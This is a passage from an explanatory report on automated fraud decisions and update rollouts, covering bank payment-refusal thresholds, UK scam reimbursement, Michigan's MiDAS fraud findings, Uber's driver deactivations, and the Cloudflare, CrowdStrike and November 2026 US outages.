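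The roofer's bank also scores the payment. If several suspicious payments arrive, it may close his account because it decides he is a mule, someone who receives stolen money and passes it on. Closing the account does far more harm than refusing one payment, because he can no longer pay for materials or receive what customers owe him. Suppose a mistaken closure costs him £5,000, and leaving a real mule's account open lets £10,000 through. By the cost formula for automated responses, the bank should close the account only if the chance that he is a mule exceeds 33%. Five flagged payments may be weak evidence, since a roofer's new customers are all paying him for the first time.

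### Whose costs set the threshold

The same formula gives the threshold for refusing the clerk's payment. If the payment is fraudulent, refusing it saves £2,000. If it is genuine, refusing it costs the bank about £30 in staff time and lost goodwill. Refusing the payment is worthwhile when the probability of fraud exceeds 30/2,030, or about 1.5%. The clerk's payment is above that threshold, so the bank refuses it.

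But the refusal also harms the clerk, because the roofer gives her slot to someone else and her roof leaks for another month. If that harm amounts to £300, a mistaken refusal costs £330 in total and the threshold rises to 330/2,330, or 14%. The bank should now release her payment, even though the payment and the model are the same.

The table also shows that the size of the payment matters. It holds the harm to the customer at £300 for every payment, although refusing a large one, such as a house deposit, could cause much more.

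| Payment | Threshold counting only the bank's £30 | Threshold counting the customer's £300 too |
|---|---|---|
| £300 | 9% | 52% |
| £2,000 | 1.5% | 14% |
| £20,000 | 0.15% | 1.6% |

A bank that uses one threshold for every amount will therefore refuse too many small payments or too few large ones.

These figures count the whole £2,000 as a loss, whoever bears it. A bank concerned only with its own losses would count just the share it has to pay, which depends on reimbursement rules. The UK is the only country that requires banks to reimburse victims of APP scams, as Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The table applies these rules to the £2,000 payment, ignoring the excess of up to £100 that firms may deduct.

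| Who bears the £2,000 loss | Sending bank's share | Sending bank refuses above |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | £0 | Never |
| The two banks, half each | £1,000 | 2.9% |
| The sending bank | £2,000 | 1.5% |

A bank that bears none of the loss from scams has no financial reason to stop them. Making it reimburse victims gives it a reason, but also encourages it to refuse too many genuine payments. Suppose 20 payments each have a 5% chance of being fraud, so that on average one is a scam and 19 are genuine. Refusing all 20 costs the sending bank £570 for the 19 mistakes and saves it £1,000 in reimbursement, so the bank gains by refusing. But when everyone's costs are counted, the refusals do £6,270 of harm to prevent a £2,000 loss.

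Compensation for mistaken refusals could correct this. If the sending bank owed £135 for each genuine payment it refused, a mistake would cost it £165 and its threshold would rise to 14%. The compensation is less than the customer's £300 because the bank bears only half of the fraud loss. Scams also cause distress, and valuing it at £500 per victim would lower the threshold based on everyone's costs from 14% to 12%.

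### What happened after banks had to pay

The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the UK rule, commissioned an evaluation of the rule's first year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms strengthened their checks on both outgoing and incoming payments. The new incentive was clearest for receiving firms, which did not have to share the cost before.

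The largest falls came at firms where fraud rates had been highest, which suggests that the rule was partly responsible. But the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Some fraud probably also moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges.

The share of all scam losses that firms reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%. For claims that firms accept as eligible, the share is 88%, or £316 million in the 18 months to March 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Since October 2024, firms overall have rejected 3% of claims because the customer was not careful enough, but one firm rejected more than a quarter on that ground and others rejected none. A firm that reimburses victims less often has less incentive to prevent scams.

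Frontier Economics estimates that the rule costs firms £44 million to £56 million a year, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. This estimate leaves out the cost of genuine payments that firms refused. If each mistaken refusal cost £300, between about 57,000 and 97,000 a year would cancel the benefit. That is only 155 to 265 a day across the country. The break-even number could be higher, because scams would probably have grown without the rule.

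These figures don't show how many such refusals there were. Frontier Economics found more friction, mainly for riskier payments and customers, but limited evidence of wider harm. It looked at whether use of the UK's instant payment system had fallen and, at one provider, whether fewer customers completed payments started through another company's app. Neither measure would reveal a few hundred wrongly refused customers a day, because nearly all of them would keep making payments.

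Banks' figures on the fraud they have stopped need similar care. UK firms prevented £1.68 billion of fraud in 2025, or 70p in every £1 attempted, according to Payment Expert (2026). The 70p figure is right only if attempted fraud is the sum of that £1.68 billion and the £703 million lost to unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen cards. It leaves out the £576 million lost to APP scams, so it is probably a poor measure of how many scams banks stop.

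None of these figures includes genuine payments refused or genuine accounts closed. The regulator plans to consult on the reimbursement rules in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). The regulator could use the consultation to propose that firms estimate and publish both numbers.

### Why a bank cannot see its own mistakes

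When a bank releases a payment, it eventually finds out about most frauds because victims complain. When it refuses one, it can't observe whether the payment would have turned out to be fraudulent, so it has no outcome to compare with its fraud score. A customer's complaint about the refusal doesn't prove that the payment was genuine, because a scam victim who still trusts the scammer will complain just as strongly as someone making a genuine purchase.

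The missing outcomes can also distort the next model. If the bank records each refusal as fraud and trains on those records, the model will give a higher score to payments like the clerk's, such as another customer's first payment to a roofer. When the bank refuses that payment, it records another fraud. The bank's reported precision could rise while it refused more genuine customers.

Banks find out whether the payments they released were fraudulent, but often late. Victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise they are being scammed, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Under the UK rule, victims have 13 months to report a scam. If a bank retrains its model every month and labels every payment without a complaint as genuine, it will train the model to classify the newest scams as safe.

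Late reports can even reverse a trend. The £576 million figure for APP scams comes from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) and was 19% higher than the year before. Ruth Ray, who leads UK Finance's work on economic crime, argues that reimbursement is not stopping fraud. Frontier Economics, however, reports a 21% fall. The results differ partly because UK Finance counts a scam when a firm closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the customer sent the money. Many investment scams in the 2025 claims probably began before the rule existed. UK Finance replies that the evaluation misses slow scams that victims have yet to report, which Frontier Economics accepts as a limitation. The evidence for a fall is therefore reasonably good for scams that victims notice quickly, but weak for investment and romance scams.

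A bank can partly correct for late fraud reports by grouping payments by the month the customer sent them and tracking how reports accumulate. If 80% of frauds are usually reported within three months, the bank can estimate the total by dividing its three-month count by 0.8. The estimate will be too low if a new kind of scam takes longer to be reported than earlier ones.

### Letting a random few through

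A bank can learn directly what would have happened to refused payments only by releasing some of them. It picks a small random share of the payments it would otherwise refuse, sends them, and waits for fraud reports. If 300 of 1,000 such payments are reported as fraud, the precision of its refusals (the share that are actually fraudulent) is about 30%, give or take 3 points at 95% confidence. With 100 payments, the margin would be about 9 points. If one fraud in five is still unreported when the bank counts, the true figure is nearer 38%.

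The test has a net cost of £369,000 if the bank recovers none of the stolen money. The 300 frauds cost £2,000 each, or £600,000 in total. The other 700 payments are genuine, and allowing them avoids mistaken refusals that would have cost £330 each, or £231,000 in total.

The results can be worth much more than that. Suppose the bank refuses 100,000 payments a year, and 20,000 of them have scores just above the threshold. About 200 of the 1,000 released payments would come from this group. If ten of those are frauds, precision in the group is about 5%, give or take 3 points, well below the 14% needed to justify refusal. Refusing all 20,000 prevents £2 million of fraud but does about £6.3 million of harm. Releasing them would save everyone combined about £4.3 million a year.

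The bank itself would lose money by acting on this. It pays only half of the £2 million, and the 19,000 mistaken refusals cost it £570,000, so it gains about £430,000 a year by continuing to refuse. A bank may therefore have little reason to run the test unless a regulator requires it or mistaken refusals cost it more.

The bank could answer the most useful question with a smaller, much cheaper test. If it releases only 200 payments from the group just above the threshold, it learns as much about that group as it would from the larger test, and loses about £20,000 to about ten frauds. It learns nothing about the highest-scoring payments, but those are the ones it is least likely to release, whatever it finds.

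The ethical objection is serious, because the bank suspects that some customers are about to lose money and lets it happen. Refunding them isn't enough. In a survey that Frontier Economics cites, 85% of APP scam victims reported long-term effects. At that rate, about 255 of the 300 victims in the large test would suffer such effects even if they were fully refunded, and criminals would still have £600,000.

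However, the bank already experiments on customers when it refuses payments without knowing how many are genuine. Customers whose genuine payments it refuses didn't agree to that either, and without a test the mistakes could continue for years.

The case for testing is strongest for stolen cards, where the customer usually notices a strange payment and gets a refund. For scams, a bank should limit the test to smaller payments just above the threshold. It should exclude people it knows to be vulnerable and any payment the law requires it to stop. It should also refund every victim in full, without applying the excess or arguing about how careful they were. Someone outside the fraud team should approve the test and be able to end it, for example after 20 frauds.

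A gentler alternative is to hold a random sample of payments and investigate each one thoroughly, by calling the customer and asking the receiving bank about the payee. The bank releases no money until someone has checked, but a victim coached by the scammer may mislead the investigator. The bank can get better answers by calling again a week later, after the scammer's deadline has passed.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings, 2013 to 2015

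Michigan's unemployment agency shows how long errors can last when nobody checks a sample. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared the earnings claimants reported with those their employers reported. When the two differed, the software automatically decided whether the claimant had committed fraud and began collecting the money, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. It could intercept tax refunds and take part of people's wages.

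When the software flagged someone, it sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire to answer within ten days. According to the court opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* (vLex), certain answers led to an automatic finding of fraud. Many people never saw the questions because the agency had sent them to online accounts they had stopped using when their benefits ended.

Many of the discrepancies arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread them evenly over 13 weeks. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits, she would appear to have been working for $500 a week while she claimed. This practice accounted for 72% of the findings reversed by that point in the review, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

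In December 2014, Michigan's unemployment agency told Grant Bauserman that he had misled it and owed $19,910, according to the record in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). He appealed on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before anyone had resolved the appeal. In September it looked at the information he had sent, found that he had been entitled to his benefits all along, and returned the money.

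Teddy Broe missed his deadline because the notices went to an online account he no longer used. He wrote to the agency in April 2015 to explain this, and it took his tax refunds in May. It first rejected his appeal as too late, then found in his favour in November.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the logic the software used to find fraud, and that his advice "went unheeded". The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan records in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* that the agency's director switched off the automatic fraud findings around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The following month, the US Department of Labor told her that software was not allowed to make such findings, which she disputed.

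Appeals could not keep up, and the backlog of cases waiting for a judge passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Nearly two years later, in January 2017, a federal judge ordered the unemployment agency to stop collecting money from anyone affected until staff had reviewed their case and sent a new notice (Associated Press, 2017).

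The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from an early review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The complete figures are in State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed:

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
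|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The precision of the computer's findings was therefore about 15%. Investigators did better, though they may have had a different mix of cases, and the review still reversed almost half of their findings. When the agency reversed a finding, the person had usually received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The software could detect a discrepancy, but it had no good evidence of intent, which the penalties depended on.

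Appeals would have been a poor guide to these errors. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions that reached them. That figure covers more than fraud, so it isn't directly comparable, but a manager who relied on it could have badly underestimated the 85%. Reviewing 200 random fraud findings in the first months would have revealed the problem. The review would not have exposed anybody to fraud, because the files already existed.

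The agency refunded more than $20.8 million after the review, but by then some of the people it had accused had lost homes, vehicles or the chance to rent, or had gone bankrupt. Some were still failing credit checks years later, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

The courts took even longer. Bauserman sued in September 2015. In 2019 Michigan's Supreme Court limited the class action to people whose money the agency had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, six months before he sued. The court confirmed in 2022 that the plaintiffs could seek damages, and the State of Michigan (2022) then agreed to pay $20 million. In January 2024 a judge approved the settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

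A separate federal case was less successful for the plaintiffs. Only four remained by the time the Sixth Circuit decided *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), and the court ruled for the two agency supervisors because the procedures in those four cases had not violated clearly established law. Shavell's model assumes that victims sue only some of the time, and in Michigan even people with a good case could lose their claim if they found out too late.

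### The drivers Uber removed

Uber's case is closer to a bank closing an account. The company told four drivers that it had permanently deactivated their accounts for fraud, and three of the messages gave no details of what the drivers had done. The drivers went to court in Amsterdam, lost on this point at first, and won on appeal in April 2023.

Uber said that its software only looked for signs of fraud, using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team made the final decision after considering other facts. The appeal court found that these reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner, 2023). According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber gave no examples of the team contacting a driver after a temporary block and basing its decision on the conversation.

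Uber interviewed the fourth driver before removing him, and the court accepted that a person had probably played a real part in that decision. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court treated the other three decisions as fully automated, and EU data-protection law restricts such decisions. An interview takes perhaps half an hour, which is too slow for an instant payment but reasonable before ending someone's livelihood.

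After the drivers won, a lower court found in October 2023 that Uber had still not told two of them how the software had reached its decision. Uber had described only the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed. By then it owed €584,000 in penalties, growing by €4,000 a day, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. ADCU, the drivers' union, backed the case, but *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), from the EU agency Eurofound, gives the same figures.

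The Dutch data protection authority separately fined Uber over automated suspensions between 2018 and 2022, including suspensions of drivers Uber suspected of fraud. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber* includes Uber's reply that these suspensions were usually brief and that it never closed accounts permanently without human review. After the Amsterdam ruling, that reply raises the question of what the reviewers did.

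### Notice, reasons, appeal and restoration

Both histories suggest that redress has to begin before the worst harm. A bank can hold a payment within a second, but it should give a customer a chance to answer before closing her account, reporting her as a fraudster or keeping her money. The table gives one possible set of limits.

| Action | Notice | Decision on an appeal | If the bank was wrong |
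|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a payment | At once, saying when the hold ends | Within an hour | Send the payment |
| Refuse a payment | At once, with the main reasons | The same day | Send it and pay any late fees |
| Restrict an account | At once, through two channels | Within two days | Lift the limits and correct the record |
| Close an account | Before closure, with an offer to talk | Before closure | Keep it open and withdraw any warnings sent to others |

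Notice has to reach the person. Broe's agency would have known that he had not opened its messages if it had checked. A bank that gets no reply should try a letter or a phone call, and the time limit for an appeal should start only when the customer has received the notice. As with a locked-out employee, the bank should use contact details that predate any suspicious activity.

The reasons a bank gives must be specific enough for the customer to answer. The clerk can't respond usefully to "Unusual activity", but "You have not paid this account before, and the name on it is different from the one you typed" lets her reply that the roofer trades under his company's name. It also lets a scam victim see that something is wrong. A bank that has only a 14% probability of fraud should say that it is checking a payment and avoid making an accusation. It should accuse someone only when it has evidence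 of fraud, and it should then make the accusation clear. In Michigan, the federal court found that the agency's forms did not adequately tell people that it was accusing them of fraud.

Staff who decide appeals need enough time, as do the analysts who approve containment. Suppose a bank's refusals lead to 300 appeals a day, some of them from thieves and scam victims. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them takes 100 hours, which requires about 13 people on eight-hour shifts. If appeals arrive faster than staff can decide them, the bank should refuse fewer payments and use holds and warnings instead. An agency following a similar rule would have stopped issuing new fraud findings long before 26,000 people were waiting.

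While an appeal on a restricted account is pending, the customer should be able to receive wages and pay for rent, food and heating. A small daily limit protects the bank if the customer turns out to be a money mule. Allowing these transactions also gives the bank more time to decide, because a two-day wait does much less harm to someone who can still buy food.

Restoration means undoing everything that followed from the mistake. To do this, the bank needs a list of everyone it warned, such as other banks and credit agencies, so it should start the list when it sends the first warning. It also has to correct its own data. If the payment is still labeled as fraud, the clerk's next payment to the roofer may get an even higher fraud score, and the next model will learn from the wrong label.

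### Do explanations help fraudsters?

Uber argued that explaining its fraud checks would help people get around them and reveal trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, because a thief who learns that a bank flags payments to new payees can send a few small payments first, wait a week, and then empty the account. The R-CAID test mentioned earlier also suggests that inside knowledge helps attackers.

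But an honest customer mostly needs information about her own payment, and a thief already knows much of it. He knows that the payee is new, for example, because he added it. Even without an explanation, he can learn a lot by trying payments of different sizes and seeing which go through. A bank that gives no reasons mainly disadvantages people who make one payment and have no way to experiment.

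According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the Amsterdam court required Uber to disclose the factors it had considered and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. Withholding everything was disproportionate because Uber could disclose part of the information and still protect its secrets. A bank could do the same by naming the two or three facts that mattered most while keeping exact thresholds and the full list of signals secret.

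Some facts would still be dangerous to reveal, such as that the bank has linked an account to a criminal group it is watching. In those cases, a reviewer outside the fraud team should see the full evidence and decide the appeal, and the bank should at least tell the customer about this review. The bank should limit such cases to a list of reasons agreed in advance, because otherwise staff will soon start treating every reason as too sensitive to share.

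A bank that believes its explanations reveal too much to fraudsters can test them. It can give one team of authorised attackers the notices that customers would receive, give another team no notices, and compare how much simulated fraud each gets through. If the first team does much better, the bank should find out which of the stated reasons helped and make those vaguer. If the teams do about equally well, the bank has no good security argument for withholding explanations from customers.

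## Releasing model and rule updates safely

When a bank changes a threshold or a vendor learns to recognise a new attack, the change has to reach every machine that makes decisions. Banks and vendors usually want this to happen fast, because attackers switch addresses and rewrite their tools within hours. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for websites, reports that a customer's new security rule reaches 90% of its servers within seconds (Cloudflare, 2026).

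That speed leaves nobody time to notice a mistake. If a faulty file reaches a million machines in the same minute, they fail together, and spare machines don't help because they received the same file.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's bot-management service uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request to a website is to come from software instead of a person. Website owners use the scores to decide which requests to block. The model depends on a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to judge a request. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new bots.

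At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the access permissions in the database behind this file. The query that built the file retrieved a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database. Before the change, it returned columns from only one database. Afterwards, it also returned columns from the underlying table in a second database, so the file contained many duplicate features (Cloudflare, 2025).

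The proxies, the programs that pass visitors' requests on to websites, reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the roughly 60 the model used. Cloudflare says the feature file doubled in size, but doubling 60 gives only 120, so the file either more than doubled or already listed features the model didn't use. The code that loaded the file didn't handle loading failures, so when the file exceeded the limit, the proxy crashed and visitors saw an error page instead of the website.

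Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which didn't crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors. Nobody had retrained the model or changed a threshold, and even a careful pre-launch test of the model's error rates would have missed the fault.

Cloudflare was introducing the new permissions gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. The query ran every five minutes, and it produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that had the new permissions. The network would receive a bad file and fail, then receive a good one and recover. Internal errors rarely behave like that, so staff suspected a huge flood of traffic from attackers. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely on other companies' equipment, then went down by coincidence, and this persuaded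 some of the team that an attacker was targeting both.

The gradual rollout protected nobody, because the file went everywhere at once. A staged release contains a fault only if the effects of the change stay within the stage.

| Time (UTC) | Minutes since first errors | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:28 | 0 | Customers' visitors start to see errors |
| 11:31 | 3 | An automated test detects the problem |
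| 13:05 | 97 | Staff route two internal services around the failing proxy |
| 13:37 | 129 | The team concentrates on restoring an old version of the file |
| 14:24 | 176 | Staff stop the network from producing and sending new files |
| 14:30 | 182 | A good file reaches the whole network |
| 17:06 | 338 | All services are back to normal |

ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, also saw failures begin at about 11:30. Detection took three minutes, sending out the good file took six, and diagnosis took most of the remaining time. A rule that automatically restored an earlier file and blocked new ones when errors surged could have ended the outage much sooner, without anyone first having to understand the cause.

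Customers who weren't already signed in couldn't change their settings to work around the outage, because Cloudflare's login page relied on one of its own products to check that visitors were human, and that product had failed. When the service recovered, the backlog of people trying to log in overwhelmed the page again for most of an hour.

### What Cloudflare changed afterwards

A similar failure followed seventeen days later, on 5 December. Cloudflare staff were protecting customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. They changed a security tool across the whole network at once, and 28% of the applications behind the network stopped working for about 25 minutes.

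Cloudflare had long released new software in stages, starting with its own employees' traffic, but it had exempted configuration, the settings and data files that control how the software behaves. After the second outage, it put other work aside to fix this. In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that the project was finished and said that most internal configuration changes now go out gradually, with automatic monitoring and rollback. For some services, non-paying customers get each change first. This protects the most critical customers but exposes non-paying ones to faulty changes, and they have probably not agreed to be testers.

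A proxy that can't read a new feature file now keeps using the old one. If it has no old one, it lets traffic through without a bot score. The company also built backup staff access to 18 key services, because its own security checks had slowed down the people trying to repair the network. More than 200 employees practised using the backup access in April 2026.

Cloudflare says these changes would have prevented both outages. That is plausible for the November outage, because the bad file broke proxies immediately and visibly. A fault that takes a week to appear could still get past the monitoring.

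### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The best-known failure of this kind occurred on 19 July 2024, when an update from CrowdStrike sent more than 8 million Windows computers into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update contained detection rules, which CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) treats as separate from the AI models in the same product.

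CrowdStrike had introduced a new type of rule that February. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. The tests and the first few real rules didn't reveal the mismatch because they had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the program never had to look for that value. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value there. CrowdStrike's checking software passed the rule because it was written on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs. Customers' computers then tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

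Both companies made the mistake of trusting a file because it came from inside the company and sending it everywhere at once. Recovery was very different because Cloudflare owned the failing servers and could replace the file in minutes, while CrowdStrike's software ran on its customers' computers. That software started early in the boot process, so a restart could bring the crash straight back, possibly before the computer had time to download a corrected file. It took ten days, until 29 July, for about 99% of the Windows machines running the software to come back online.

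CrowdStrike concluded that every new rule should go out in stages. It now sends each one to a small test group first, then to larger and larger groups, waiting after each step to see the effects. Customers can also choose where and when to install the rules.

### The US outages of November 2026

In 2026, AI models began finding software flaws much faster than people had. Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bank of America assigned 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors to work on flaws that AI had found (PYMNTS, *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Then, between 12 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, the US air traffic control system, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the classified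 internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA).

Bank of America gave the clearest confirmation that patches were involved. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed recent glitches on real-time cybersecurity patching linked to AI (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). JPMorgan's spokesman blamed a software bug in a hardware system on the bank's premises (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). The NSA referred only to "scheduled routine maintenance", and Apple blamed an internal update (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). A rushed patch could have caused any of the problems at JPMorgan, the NSA and Apple, but none of them said that one had.

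That claim came from other people, several of them unnamed. Stanciuc reports that three people familiar with private talks told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had blamed rushed fixes when speaking to members of Congress. Unnamed people also said the NSA's outage might be linked to a series of software upgrades, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say*. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked botched patches to both the NSA and the bank outages, Forlini (2026) reports in *A failure of implementation*. But Warner himself called his assessment preliminary and named no affected systems, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026).

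At least one of the outages had a different explanation. Microsoft (2026) blames a dormant defect in the version of Windows that its email service used. Three ordinary conditions coincided on 12 November and exposed it: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the email servers, and North American demand was at its peak. According to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), the defect dated from a July update. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said the week's failures had distinct causes.

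Even where patches were to blame, these accounts describe AI finding the flaws and organisations choosing to install many fixes quickly, not a defensive AI acting alone. Warner did not believe that rogue AI was responsible (Walsh, 2026, *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are*). But AI may have influenced the people who approved the fixes. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the approver sees a recommendation but not the systems that the patch touches. Nobody has published what the tools recommended or how urgent they made the flaws appear, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed to the haste.

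Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance sees the disruption from patching as necessary to fix security flaws. Attackers can exploit a known flaw while a firm is still testing the fix, and he expects the surge in patches to peak and then decline as firms repair their underlying software. He compares patching to closing a cracked bridge, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse.

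He is right that leaving the holes open could be worse, but that is a stronger reason to install the patches than to install them all at once. The decline may also take a while to arrive. Geller (2026), in *What the hell is going on?*, expects businesses to struggle with ageing systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws.

### What half an hour's delay costs

Suppose a vendor protects a million machines and one update in 10,000 crashes every machine that installs it. The vendor sends each update to 1% of the machines, waits 30 minutes, and releases it to the other 990,000 only if nothing has gone wrong. On average, the wait avoids 990,000 ÷ 10,000 = 99 machine outages per update.

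Machines that get the update later are also unprotected for longer. If attackers take over one unprotected machine in 100,000 per hour, and the update would have stopped them, the half-hour delay results in 990,000 ÷ 100,000 × 0.5, or about 5, compromised machines. Avoiding 99 outages is worth 5 compromises unless a compromise does more than about 20 times as much harm as an outage.

The number of machines cancels out. If q is the probability that an update is faulty, r the share of waiting machines that attackers take per hour, and t the wait in hours, then waiting pays when

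cost of a compromise ÷ cost of an outage < q / (r × t)

The answer changes a great deal with the circumstances. The table keeps the wait at 30 minutes.

| Situation | Faulty updates | Machines taken per hour | Wait unless a compromise costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 outages |
| Hurried update, few attacks | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 200 outages |
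| Routine update, mass attack under way | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 outages |
| Hurried update, mass attack under way | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 outages |

A vendor should therefore wait longer before releasing a hurried update than a routine one, unless a mass attack has already begun. In that case the vendor should usually release the update at once, since a compromise nearly always does more harm than two outages.

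In the laptop example from the discussion of automated response, a compromise costs $50,000, which is 250 times the $200 cost of an outage. At those costs, a 30-minute wait for a routine update does more harm than good, and the longest worthwhile wait is 2.4 minutes. But the $200 assumes that the help desk can keep up with repairs. The 99 outages are an average that reflects a 1 in 10,000 chance of 990,000 machines failing together, with far too few people to repair them. If an outage costs $2,500 a machine, the 30-minute wait breaks even.

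A short wait can still catch many faults. Cloudflare's automated test detected the bad file within three minutes of the first errors, and CrowdStrike's rule crashed computers soon after they received it. But waiting minutes or hours would not have revealed Microsoft's July defect, which stayed dormant until November. If the first group has only a 50% chance of revealing a fault during the wait, the 20 in the calculation drops to 10.

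The first group also has to resemble the rest. If a fault affects one machine in 1,000, a random group of 10,000 will contain about ten affected machines, but a random group of 100 will probably contain none. Microsoft's defect was specific to an unusual configuration, so a test group of ordinary office computers would have missed it, whatever the group's size.

The number of mass failures also depends on how often a vendor updates. At a fault rate of 1 in 10,000, a vendor that updates once a day would have one mass failure about every 27 years on average, while one that rebuilds a file every five minutes, as Cloudflare did, would have about ten a year. The second vendor could rebuild the file less often, or let several versions move through the stages at the same time.

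Sometimes a firm can avoid the choice by blocking access to the vulnerable part of a program while it tests the patch. Cloudflare similarly argues that the architecture around a flaw matters more than how fast anyone patches it.

### A release procedure

The vendor should first check each file as untrusted input. A program can reject a file that has duplicate entries, too many features or three times as many rows as the previous version. The vendor should then load the file into the same software that customers run, because CrowdStrike's separate checker was built on the same mistaken assumption that caused the crash. It should also test each field with a real value, not just a wildcard.

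A correctly formatted update can still cause bad decisions. The vendor should run the new version on recorded events and compare its verdicts with the old version's. It should also test the update against a list of items that must never be flagged. Such a test would have stopped the April 2026 update that made Microsoft's security software treat legitimate root certificates as malware, if Microsoft's list had included those certificates.

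The vendor should then release the update in stages, first to its own machines, then to a small group that includes every important type of customer system, and then to larger groups. Before starting, the vendor writes down how long each stage will last and which measurement results would make it stop the release.

The vendor should count crashes, and because a crashed machine often can't report anything, it should treat silence as a failure. If a model blocks people, the vendor should also count the blocks. A rise in refused sign-ins from 0.5% to 3% could come from a bad update or a real attack, and comparing the rate with that of machines still on the old version helps to tell which. If their rate stays at 0.5%, the update is probably at fault. If it also rises to 3%, the cause is something else and going back to the old version won't help. A comparison like this might have exposed the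 false alerts behind the Entra lockouts before they reached every customer.

Rollback should start automatically when a measurement crosses its limit, because diagnosis can take hours. Each machine should store the last good version and return to it on its own after, say, two crashes in a row, since it may be unable to reach the vendor for instructions. But an old version becomes less useful every day, and an attacker who can make updates fail could keep a machine on it indefinitely. The machine should therefore raise an alarm when its version passes a certain age.

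The deployer also needs some control over when updates arrive, because the vendor doesn't know what each machine does. The accounts clerk's employer could let a few office laptops take new rules immediately, the rest an hour later, and the server that runs the production line only after the day's shift. But if every customer chose to go last, nobody would test the update first, and some would forget to update at all. Vendors should offer delays of hours or a few days with a fixed end, and keep their own first group to test each update.

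During a mass attack, the firm needs a faster release process. It can shorten the stages or skip the wait, but it should keep the automated checks, which take seconds and would have caught Cloudflare's oversized file. A named person should decide when to use this process, because people under pressure can start to treat every update as an emergency.

### Failing open or closed

Sometimes neither the new version nor the last good one works, and the control has to either let everything through or block everything. The cost formula for automated responses can help the firm choose. Without a working model, the firm has no score for each event, so the only probability it can use in the formula is the base rate.

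Fraud makes up about 0.002% of payments by value, far below the 14% chance of fraud needed to justify refusing a £2,000 payment in the earlier example. A bank that refused every payment while its fraud checks were down would therefore do far more harm than it prevented. But fraud will rise once thieves discover that the checks are down, and they may have caused the breakdown themselves. The bank can limit this risk by letting through small payments to familiar payees and holding the rest.

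A firm should make this choice separately for each function, and it often has an option between the two extremes.

| Function that breaks | What should happen | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bot filter on a public website | Let visitors in | Blocking everyone does what an attacker would want |
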